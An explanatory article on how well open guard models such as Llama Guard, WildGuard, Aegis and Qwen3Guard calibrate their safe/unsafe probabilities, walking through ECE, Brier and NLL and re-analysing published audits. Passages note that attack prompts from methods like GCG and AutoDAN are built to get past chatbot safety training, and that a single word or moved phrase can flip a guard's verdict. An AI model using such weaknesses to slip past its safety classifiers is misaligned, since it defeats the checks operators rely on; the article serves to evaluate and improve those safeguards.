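# Measured calibration of open guard models: Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and others

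## What a guard model's confidence is and how its calibration is measured

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label messages in a chatbot conversation as safe or unsafe. It runs alongside the chatbot, so the system can refuse a user's message or withhold the chatbot's answer if the guard labels it unsafe. Researchers also use guards offline, for instance to count how often an attack on a chatbot succeeded. Meta released Llama Guard, an early and influential example, in December 2023. NVIDIA, Google, IBM, Alibaba and several research institutes have since published guards whose weights anyone can download.

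Each label comes with a probability. A guard may label two messages "unsafe", one with probability 0.97 and the other with probability 0.55. An operator might want to block the first and send the second to a human reviewer. That policy only makes sense if the guard is right about 97 percent of the time when its probability is 0.97, and about 55 percent of the time when it is 0.55. Calibration is the degree to which the probabilities match the success rates. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad audit of calibration in openly released guards.

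### Prompts and responses

Guard models perform prompt classification, which means detecting whether the user's message is harmful, and response classification, which means detecting whether the chatbot's answer is harmful, given the user's message.

A prompt and its response can have different labels. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot answers that they should go to the zoo and steal one. The prompt is safe, but the response is unsafe and falls under criminal planning. In an example from the published training data of *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for a paragraph on the inherent nature of people from the Middle East, written in French to keep it confidential, and the chatbot declines. This prompt is harmful, but the response is not.

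Llama Guard uses the same weights to classify user messages and chatbot responses, and only the instruction changes. When it classifies a response, the input still includes the user's message, so a guard can in principle react to the message when it should be classifying the response.

### Reading a probability off two tokens

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. A guard gives its decision in one token, called the verdict token. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" on its first line and, if the verdict is unsafe, lists the violated categories on a second line. Inan and colleagues use the probability of the first token as the guard's score.

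WildGuard answers yes or no on three separate lines to whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. Because the answer on response harm comes last, its probability also depends on the two answers the model has already written.

To put different guards on the same footing, Liu and colleagues throw away the rest of the vocabulary and apply the softmax to the two verdict tokens alone:

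$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here $z$ is the token's logit, and for guards like WildGuard, "yes" and "no" replace "unsafe" and "safe". Suppose a guard gives 0.90 to "unsafe", 0.06 to "safe" and the remaining 0.04 to all other words. The unsafe probability is then 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94. This probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.98 when the "unsafe" logit is 3.9 higher.

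A guard model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the verdict it chose. If it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.03, its verdict is "safe" and its confidence is 0.97. Confidence in a two-way decision therefore never falls below 0.5.

### Calibration and its error

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of $p$,

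$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

If a guard is calibrated, 80 of 100 verdicts with confidence 0.8 should be right. A guard is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence is lower. It can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

Nobody can check the definition directly, because confidence is a continuous quantity and a test set is finite. Researchers instead group verdicts of similar confidence into bins and compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size:

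$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of verdicts in bin $m$, and $n$ the total number of verdicts. Liu and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. Since confidence starts at 0.5, only the top eight can contain verdicts. As a rule of thumb, they treat an ECE above 10 percent as poor calibration. ECE has weaknesses, including its dependence on the choice of bins, but nearly every study of guards reports it. Some papers give it as a fraction, so 0.112 is the same as 11.2 percent.

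### A worked example

Take 100 verdicts from an imaginary guard, at three levels of confidence.

| Verdicts | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.98 | 70 | 0.875 | 0.105 | 8.4 points |
| 12 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.583 | 0.217 | 2.6 points |
| 8 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.2 points |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 11.2 percent. The guard is right 82 times out of 100 overall, and its mean confidence is 92.8 percent, a difference of 10.8 points. The ECE is slightly larger than this difference because the guard is marginally underconfident in the 0.60 bin. ECE takes absolute values, so that bin's gap adds to the total instead of cancelling a little of the overconfidence in other bins, as it would in a plain average.

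A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, represents perfect calibration. Bars that stop below it show overconfidence, and bars that rise above it show underconfidence. For our imaginary guard, the bar at 0.60 rises just above the diagonal, the bar at 0.80 stops far below it, and the bar at 0.98 stops about half as far below.

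The middle bar's prominence is misleading because it represents only 12 verdicts, and one verdict more or less would move it by eight points. Most of the error is in the bar at 0.98, which holds 80 verdicts. Guo and colleagues warn that a reliability diagram does not show how many items each bin holds, so they print a histogram of confidence above each diagram. For this guard, the histogram would have one tall column at the right edge and two short ones.

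To see what the 11.2 percent means in use, suppose an operator sends every verdict with confidence below 0.9 to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees 20 items and can correct 8 mistakes. The other 80 verdicts all have confidence 0.98 and go through without review, and 10 of them are wrong. A confidence of 0.98 implies between one and two mistakes among those 80.

### Penalties on single probabilities

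ECE works on groups. Two other measures score each item on its own and average the result. With $\hat{p}_i$ for the unsafe probability of item $i$ and $y_i$ for its label (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe), they are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\,\bigr]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The Brier score is a mean squared error, and no single item's error can exceed 1. NLL has no upper limit, so a wrong verdict given with near certainty can raise it a great deal. In the worked example, the ten mistakes at confidence 0.98 account for 64 percent of the Brier score of 0.150 and 71 percent of the NLL of 0.554.

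These penalties depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so they are not pure measures of calibration, but they can detect a useless guard that ECE misses. For example, a guard that outputs 0.5 for everything, on a test set that is half unsafe, has an ECE of zero because it is right half the time with confidence 0.5. Its poor Brier score (0.25) and NLL (0.69) reflect its inability to separate safe from unsafe inputs. The guard in the worked example does only moderately better on NLL, even though it is right 82 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reports both penalties for image classifiers to confirm that its findings do not depend on the choice of ECE.

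### F1 and AUPRC, which measure something else

Papers that introduce a guard usually lead with F1 or AUPRC, and neither depends on calibration.

F1 scores a guard's verdicts at one fixed threshold, normally an unsafe probability of 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose 50 of the 100 items above are unsafe, and the guard flags 39 of them along with 7 safe ones. Precision is then 39/46, recall is 39/50, and F1 is 81 percent. The false-alarm rate is 14 percent (7 of 50 safe items flagged), and the miss rate is 22 percent (11 of 50 unsafe items passed).

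F1 also depends on prevalence, the share of unsafe items in the test set. If the guard still makes 18 mistakes but only 10 items are unsafe, and it catches 5 of them, accuracy stays at 82 percent but F1 drops to 36 percent.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks unsafe items above safe ones, without fixing a threshold. The calculation lowers the threshold step by step, records precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Inan and colleagues prefer AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps an operator pick a threshold. Its baseline also depends on prevalence, since a guard that scores items at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of unsafe items. Llama Guard's AUPRC of 0.945 on its makers' own test prompts, about half of which are unsafe, is therefore not quite comparable with its 0.626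 on ToxicChat, where far fewer are.

Temperature scaling can change a guard's calibration without changing its accuracy, F1 or AUPRC. It divides both logits by one number, $T$, before the softmax, which leaves every verdict and the ranking of items the same. If $T$ is above 1, every probability moves towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, the three confidence levels in the worked example become 0.875, 0.67 and 0.55, and the ECE falls from 11.2 to 1.6 percent. Researchers normally choose $T$ by minimising NLL on a separate validation set, and a fitted value above 1 is a sign that the guard was overconfident.

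### The guards

Most of the published measurements come from three studies. Liu and colleagues audited nine guards. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured newer guards as baselines for their own. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, compares four guards with general-purpose language models. The table lists the guards in these studies, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

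| Guard | Maker | Size | What it classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1, 2, 3, 4 | Meta | 7B, 8B, 8B, 12B | prompts and responses |
| Aegis (Defensive, Permissive) | NVIDIA | 7B | prompts and responses |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7B | prompts, responses and refusals |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B | prompts and responses, one policy per call |
| MD-Judge | Shanghai AI Lab | 7B | responses |
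| HarmBench classifiers (Llama, Mistral) | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Center for AI Safety | 13B, 7B | responses |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2B, 5B | prompts and responses |
| NemoGuard | NVIDIA | 8B | prompts and responses |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | prompts and responses |

The makers given for the nine guards in the audit come from Liu and colleagues' conference slides. Only Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard appear in all three studies, so they are the best cases for checking one study against another. The audit leaves out ShieldGemma because of its one-policy design.

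Aegis is Llama Guard fine-tuned further on NVIDIA's data, in which annotators could mark an ambiguous item as "Needs Caution". Its two versions differ mainly in that Defensive counts these items as harmful and Permissive counts them as benign. The HarmBench classifiers have a narrower purpose than the other guards. They were trained to imitate GPT-4's decisions on whether an attack on a chatbot had worked.

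### The test sets

Many studies use the same public test sets. Liu and colleagues give these counts for the versions they used.

| Test set | Content | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | prompts with labels for eight kinds of harm | 1,158 | 522 | 31% |
| ToxicChat | real users' messages to an online demo of the chatbot Vicuna | 2,491 | 362 | 13% |
| XSTest | harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and truly unsafe ones | 250 | 200 | 44% |
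| WildGuardMix, prompts | plain requests and disguised (jailbreak) ones, largely synthetic | 971 | 754 | 44% |
| HarmBench, prompts | requests designed to elicit harmful output | 0 | 239 | 100% |
| BeaverTails | answers by the model Alpaca-7B, with human labels | 894 | 1,106 | 55% |
| SafeRLHF | answers by three Alpaca models to prompts shared with BeaverTails | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| HarmBench, responses | answers by various models, with human labels | 326 | 270 | 45% |
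| WildGuardMix, responses | answers to the WildGuardMix prompts | 1,440 | 285 | 17% |

The first five rows are for prompt classification and the last four for response classification. The audit also uses two smaller prompt sets, the Aegis Safety Test (126 safe, 233 unsafe) and SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts, all unsafe).

HarmBench's prompts and SimpleSafetyTests contain only unsafe items, so a guard can't raise a false alarm on them and any guard gets a perfect AUPRC. Calibration measured on them is also lopsided, because every "unsafe" verdict is right and every "safe" verdict is wrong, whatever the confidence.

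Two studies can name the same test set but use different items from it. BeaverTails has 33,400 test pairs. Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 of them at random to save computation, while Rao and colleagues used 3,021.

Every metric above treats the labels as correct, but they are open to dispute. For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues had three people label each item and kept the majority vote. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.55 on whether a prompt is harmful and 0.50 on whether a response is. They then ran GPT-4 over the set and inspected by hand the items where it disagreed with the vote. This probably removed some plain errors, but it cannot settle cases where reasonable people differ. If annotators split two to one on an item and the guard's verdict matches the minority label with confidence 0.98, the ECE counts that verdict as a confident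 mistake.

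## The first broad audit: nine guards on twelve test sets (Liu et al., ICLR 2025)

Liu and colleagues presented their audit in April 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested nine open guards on the same public test sets and used the same formula for each.

### What the audit measured

The audit tests six of the nine guards on both prompts and responses, and the other three, MD-Judge and the two HarmBench classifiers, only on responses.

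Seven of the test sets contain prompts and four contain responses. The twelfth is an adversarial set of 602 items from HarmBench, with prompts that automatic attack methods such as GCG and AutoDAN generated to get past a chatbot's safety training. On this set, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9 percent on prompts despite an F1 of 92.8 percent, and every guard's ECE on responses varied with the chatbot that wrote them.

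The categories of unsafe content vary across guards and across test sets, so Liu and colleagues scored only the decision between safe and unsafe. They argue that this decision matters most, because a harmful message that a guard labels "safe" reaches the user whatever its category. They reported ECE for every test and F1 for some.

Liu et al. left out ShieldGemma because its one-policy design does not fit test sets that mix many kinds of harm. They also left out commercial moderation services, such as OpenAI's, because outsiders cannot simply interpret their scores as probabilities. The findings therefore apply to open guards that cover a whole policy in one call.

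Liu et al. also cut a few very long prompts in OpenAI Moderation to a length of 1,800 and capped responses at 500 (presumably tokens in both cases). Harmful text beyond those limits could not affect the verdict.

### Calibration error on prompts

The table gives the ECE of each guard in percent. The first five test sets contain both safe and unsafe prompts, and the last two contain only unsafe prompts.

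| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Aegis | XSTest | WildGuardMix | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 33.8 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 33.4 | 13.9 | 20.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 15.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 18.6 | 12.6 | 16.5 | 59.4 | 22.0 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 30.2 | 20.5 | 16.4 | 23.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 50.5 | 22.7 |
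| Llama Guard 2 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 34.7 | 12.2 | 26.8 | 26.5 | 30.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 29.6 | 20.5 | 28.6 | 32.6 | 68.1 | 28.5 |

Every average is above the 10 percent mark for poor calibration. The averages on responses also exceed it, ranging from 11.4 percent for MD-Judge to 28.0 percent for the Llama-based HarmBench classifier.

Calibration error varies widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE is 5.0 percent on XSTest and 33.8 percent on OpenAI Moderation. Llama Guard 1 has the lowest error of the six guards on OpenAI Moderation and the highest on HarmBench. An operator who measured a guard on only one of these sets would learn little about its calibration on the others. Guards don't seem to have an advantage on their maker's own test set either, since WildGuard has the lowest error on NVIDIA's Aegis set and NVIDIA's Aegis-Defensive has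 the lowest error on WildGuardMix.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight because it has no confidence intervals and three of the sets have fewer than 400 prompts. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), a study of image classifiers, found that binned ECE can overestimate the true error by an amount that depends on the sample size and the number of bins. When only a few verdicts fall into a bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and ECE counts the difference as miscalibration whether accuracy is higher or lower.

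### How general the overconfidence is

Liu and colleagues' first finding is that guard models tend to be overconfident. Their main evidence is a confidence histogram and a reliability diagram for each guard on the WildGuardMix prompts. Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard give most of their verdicts with 90 to 100 percent confidence. Aegis-Permissive has a flatter histogram, though confidence above 90 percent is still more common than lower values.

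A histogram of this shape shows overconfidence only if accuracy is lower than confidence. An appendix table of error rates makes it possible to check this for the three Llama Guards. Llama Guard 3 misses 34.9 percent of the unsafe WildGuardMix prompts and flags 4.4 percent of the safe ones. The set has 971 safe and 754 unsafe prompts, so the model's accuracy is about 82 percent, well below the confidence of most of its verdicts.

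Most of the mistakes are unsafe prompts labelled "safe". On this set, Llama Guard 3 gives about 1,190 "safe" verdicts, of which 78 percent are right, and about 530 "unsafe" verdicts, of which 92 percent are right. Llama Guard 1 makes this mistake more often. It misses 60.9 percent of the unsafe prompts, and a third of its "safe" verdicts are wrong. Liu and colleagues also conclude from the error rates that the guards are overconfident mostly when they label inputs "safe".

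In their abstract, Liu and colleagues describe current guard models as overconfident without exception, but their own evidence supports this for only six of the nine guards. In the appendix, which has the diagrams for all nine, they name the three Llama Guards, WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers as overconfident, and write that the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge are not. Yet in the main text they read Aegis-Permissive's histogram as another sign of overconfidence.

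The temperature scaling results are consistent with the narrower claim. A temperature fitted on XSTest lowered average ECE on prompts by at most 2.2 percentage points, and it raised MD-Judge's average ECE on responses from 11.4 to 14.5 percent.

Even the Llama Guards are underconfident in some confidence bins. Confidence cannot exceed 100 percent, so in an overconfident bin the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the share of wrong verdicts. A guard that was overconfident in every bin would therefore have an ECE no higher than its error rate. Across the three Llama Guards and the five mixed prompt sets, the ECE is higher than the error rate in 13 of 15 combinations, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. Llama Guard 2, for example, is wrong on 21.1 percent of the WildGuardMix prompts and has an ECE of 26.8 percent.

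If the ECE and the error rates come from the same scores, some of the measured calibration error must be underconfidence, most likely in the "unsafe" verdicts, which are usually correct. The Llama Guards would then be overconfident in "safe" verdicts and underconfident in "unsafe" ones. A single temperature cannot correct both, because it moves all probabilities either towards 0.5 or away from it.

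### What ECE measures when every item is unsafe

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench are one-class sets. Only an "unsafe" verdict can be right on them, and this changes what ECE measures.

A guard that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic can appear badly miscalibrated on a test set of only unsafe prompts. If it gives 100 ordinary messages an unsafe probability of 0.8, 80 of them are unsafe. The test set leaves out the 20 safe messages, so the guard is right on all of the remaining 80 with a confidence of 0.8, and it appears underconfident by 20 points. Of the messages it labels "safe" with probability 0.8, 20% are unsafe. The test set includes only those, so the guard is wrong on all of them and appears badly overconfident.

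The general rule is a consequence of Bayes' theorem, and *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses it to correct classifiers when the mix of classes changes. If $\pi_y(x)$ is the right probability of class $y$ for message $x$ under the old mix, the right probability under the new mix is

$$\pi'_y(x) = \frac{w(y)\,\pi_y(x)}{\sum_k w(k)\,\pi_k(x)}$$

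where $w(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the new mix divided by its share in the old one. In a set without safe items, $w(\text{safe})$ is zero, and the right unsafe probability is 1 for every message. The only guard with perfect calibration on such a set is one that labels everything "unsafe" with complete certainty. Milder changes of mix cause milder versions of the problem. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that the calibration error of image classifiers generally grows as the class shares move away from those in the development data.

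On an all-unsafe set, ECE also has a simple upper limit:

$$\text{ECE} \le 1 - \bar{p}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Here $\bar{p}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the guard's average unsafe probability. For a right verdict, the distance between confidence and correctness is $1 - p_{\text{unsafe}}$. For a wrong verdict, the distance equals the confidence, which is the probability of "safe", again $1 - p_{\text{unsafe}}$. The two sides are equal whenever no bin contains both right and wrong verdicts. ECE on these sets therefore roughly measures how readily a guard assigns high probabilities to "unsafe". It penalises both misses and right verdicts with moderate confidence.

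The miss rates in the appendix show how much the second penalty matters for the Llama Guards. All figures are percentages.

| Guard | SimpleSafetyTests: missed | SimpleSafetyTests: ECE | HarmBench: missed | HarmBench: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 13.0 | 32.6 | 49.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.0 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 30.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |

Llama Guard 2 catches 92 of the 100 SimpleSafetyTests prompts but has an ECE of 26.5 percent. Overconfidence on the 8 prompts it missed can account for at most 8 points of that, so at least 18.5 points come from correct verdicts given with moderate confidence. Few operators would mind this underconfidence, because the guard blocks those prompts whether its confidence is moderate or high.

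Llama Guard 1's error of 68.1 percent on HarmBench, the highest in the prompt table, has the same two components. By the formula, its average unsafe probability on the set is at most 0.32, although it flags half of the prompts. Even if it gave every missed prompt a probability of zero, the flagged prompts could average no more than 0.64. The set also includes requests for copyrighted material, and whether these are unsafe depends on the policy a guard was trained on. The two Aegis guards, which are fine-tuned from Llama Guard 1, have the next highest errors on HarmBench.

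One of the audit's experiments made WildGuard behave almost like a guard that labels everything "unsafe". The experiment used contextual calibration, a correction method that needs no labelled data. It divides the probabilities a guard assigns to each prompt by those it assigns to a blank message. WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5 percent probability of being "safe", so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 199 for every prompt. WildGuard then labels any prompt "unsafe" if its original unsafe probability was above roughly 0.5 percent. Its ECE fell from 4.4 to 0.2 percent on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3 to 0.1 percent on HarmBench. On OpenAI Moderation, where two thirds of the prompts are safe, its ECE rose from 33.8 to 58.7 percent.

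*Safety-Flag* reports a similar case for a general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, which flags 85 percent of benign content. Its ECE is 3.0 percent on harmful items and 73.0 percent on benign ones.

### The ranking without the one-class sets

Two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, therefore reward a tendency to label prompts unsafe, and the published average weights all seven equally. The next table recalculates the averages from the published figures. The second column leaves out those two sets. The third does the same and weights the other five by number of prompts, so ToxicChat (2,853 prompts) counts for more than Aegis (359).

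| Guard | All seven sets | Five mixed sets | Five mixed sets, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 16.4 |

With weighting, WildGuard goes from the lowest error on the mixed sets to the highest of the six guards, mainly because of its results on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. Aegis-Permissive now has the lowest error, and Llama Guard 1 moves from a distant last place to a tie with Aegis-Defensive. The five guards behind Aegis-Permissive are within 2.6 points of one another, too close to rank on sets of this size.

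Aegis-Permissive leads under both ways of averaging the mixed sets, so its first place is the most reliable part of the new ranking. It still isn't well calibrated by the 10 percent rule, which it meets only on ToxicChat. The share of unsafe prompts in the mixed sets ranges from 13 to 65 percent, so the class mix still has an effect here, though a smaller one. Anyone choosing between these guards would do better to look at the column for the test set most like their own traffic than at any of the averages.

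The conclusion that open guards are poorly calibrated on prompts holds without the one-class sets. Only four of the 30 results on mixed sets are below 10 percent, and each comes from a different guard.

### Confidence on a message with no content

Liu and colleagues also looked for the source of the miscalibration. They gave each guard two prompts, a single space and the word "unsafe". Neither asks for anything, so "safe" is the sensible verdict on both. The table shows the probability of "safe" for the six guards that classify prompts. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the odds of "unsafe" with the word divided by the odds with the space.

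| Guard | Space | "unsafe" | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% | 17 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% | 18 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% | 8 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 75.5% | 18.2% | 14 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% | 6 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% | 4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that one token without context can cause many guards to predict "unsafe" confidently. This holds for three of the six guards, Llama Guard 1 and the two Aegis guards, which give "unsafe" a probability above 80 percent. But Aegis-Defensive already labels the blank message "unsafe", so the token reverses only two verdicts. Llama Guard 3 gives "unsafe" a probability near 50 percent, and WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 still label the token "safe".

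The word shifts every guard's odds in the same direction. It shifts WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 the most, but their verdicts stay the same because they start too far towards "safe" for the shift to take them across the threshold. A guard's confidence on these inputs therefore depends on a starting point, which its training and fixed instruction determine before it sees a message, and on a large shift in response to a single word, whether or not the word is part of a harmful request.

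Some of the Llama Guards' shift could be copying, because "unsafe" is also one of their two verdict tokens and language models often give higher probability to words that have just appeared in their input. Copying cannot explain WildGuard's result, since its verdict tokens are "yes" and "no" and its odds still rise by a factor of 17.

The test is small, with one input of each kind per guard, and real prompts are longer, but a later experiment on real prompts supports the same conclusion. Lek and colleagues, who were developing a different type of guard, revealed XSTest prompts from left to right, 10 percent at a time, and recorded the unsafe probability after each step. In guards that give their decision in a verdict token, this probability often jumped from low to near certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" to another place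 in the prompt could reverse the verdict. Such jumps would produce the histograms that Liu and colleagues found, with most verdicts near 100 percent whether or not the rest of the message is harmful.

It is less clear how much the starting point contributes to the measured error. Contextual calibration is a rough test, because it removes the starting point by assuming that a blank message should score 50 percent. Over all seven prompt sets, it lowered the average ECE of every guard except WildGuard, and Liu and colleagues describe it as impressively effective for prompts. Much of that gain comes from the one-class sets. Over the five mixed sets, it lowered average ECE only for Llama Guard 1 (19.7 to 17.8 percent) and Aegis-Defensive (19.7 to 15.2). ECE rose for the other four guards, by 0.2 points for Aegis-Permissive and 15.6 points for WildGuard.

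The problem may be that the method treats a high probability of "safe" on a blank message as in itself a bias to remove, when a blank message really is safe.

For the two Aegis guards, however, nearly all of the difference seems to come from their starting points, which are 29.4 and 53.1 percent "safe" on a blank message. After contextual calibration removes Aegis-Defensive's starting point, its ECE is within 2.3 points of the uncorrected Aegis-Permissive's on all seven sets. Before the correction, the two were up to 14.5 points apart.

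## A 2026 re-measurement with newer guards: Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard

Liu and colleagues' audit covers guards released up to 2024. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published a second broad measurement that includes newer guards from Meta, Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA. They tested twelve released guards as baselines for their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, which computes its probabilities differently.

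### How the benchmark worked

Five of the benchmark's seven test sets also appear in Liu and colleagues' audit: OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and XSTest for prompts, and SafeRLHF and BeaverTails for responses. The other two are XSTest-Response, which contains chatbots' answers to XSTest prompts, and PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Lek and colleagues dropped the prompts that PHTest's annotators had marked as controversial, so every remaining item is safe.

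They ran each guard with its maker's chat template (the fixed text around the message) and the recommended settings. They report ECE for each set, but Brier score and NLL only as averages over all seven sets. They don't say how many bins they used to compute ECE.

A wrong template can ruin a guard's scores, but Lek and colleagues' F1 results closely match the makers' own for two of the guards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the 8B model an F1 of 68.9 percent on ToxicChat and 68.8 on OpenAI Moderation. Lek and colleagues got 68.9 and 68.5. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), IBM's report on its guards, gives the 2B model 36.8 and 60.3 percent on the same two sets, and Lek and colleagues got 37.9 and 60.2. They call this model version 3.0 in their tables and 3.1 in their appendix, but the match suggests they tested 3.0, the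 version IBM's figures are for.

### Average calibration error

The table gives averages over the seven sets, sorted by ECE. It leaves out the three sizes of ShieldGemma, whose average ECE ranges from 11.9 to 19.8 percent.

| Guard | ECE (%) | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
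| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.2 | 0.118 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.6 | 0.136 | 0.52 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Newer guards are not better calibrated. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both from 2024, have the lowest ECE of the twelve released guards. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3 on all six sets that contain unsafe items. The two larger Qwen3Guard models, also from 2025, have the highest average AUPRC in the benchmark, but their ECE is around 14 percent.

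Granite Guardian 3.0 2B has by far the highest average ECE because it is poorly calibrated on prompts. Its ECE is 38.5 percent on ToxicChat and 65.4 percent on PHTest, where it flags 72 percent of the harmless prompts. On the three response sets, its ECE averages 8.8 percent, lower than Llama Guard 3's 12.2 percent. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of training methods that make guards more robust, also found that Granite Guardian models start with relatively good calibration on BeaverTails, one of the three response sets. The overall average would therefore mislead an operator who only screens responses.

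### Llama Guard 4 and the cost of near certainty

Llama Guard 4's ECE is in the middle of the table, but its NLL is 1.69 (Lek and colleagues multiply their figures by 100 and print 168.65), more than three times that of nine of the other eleven released guards. It is also the only guard in the benchmark with an NLL above 0.69, the score of a guard that always outputs 0.5.

This is probably because the guard makes some of its mistakes with almost complete certainty. For example, a guard might label two unsafe messages "safe", one with confidence 0.99 and the other with confidence 0.999999.

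| | Confidence 0.99 | Confidence 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two logits | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Gap between confidence and correctness | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Squared error (Brier) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| NLL | 4.6 | 13.8 |

Both mistakes fall in ECE's top bin and affect it almost equally, and their squared errors are almost the same. The NLL of a confident mistake is almost exactly the difference between the two logits, so it keeps growing after the confidence has practically reached 1.

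Nine mistakes like the one on the right in every 100 items would add 1.24 to the average NLL, about the whole difference between Llama Guard 4 and Llama Guard 3. They would add only 0.09 to the Brier score, which is compatible with Llama Guard 4's 0.127. We don't know how its mistakes are actually distributed, since Lek and colleagues don't give NLL for each set.

Their PHTest results offer some further evidence. If a guard were completely certain of every verdict, its ECE would equal its error rate, because all its verdicts would fall into one bin with confidence 1. Llama Guard 4 flags 6.8 percent of the PHTest prompts and has an ECE of 7.0 percent there. Llama Guard 3 flags 5.2 percent and has an ECE of 7.5 percent.

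Part of the NLL could also be an artefact of the computation. If a probability rounds to exactly zero, its logarithm is infinite, so software usually replaces the zero with a tiny constant, which then determines the penalty. Lek and colleagues don't say how they handled such cases.

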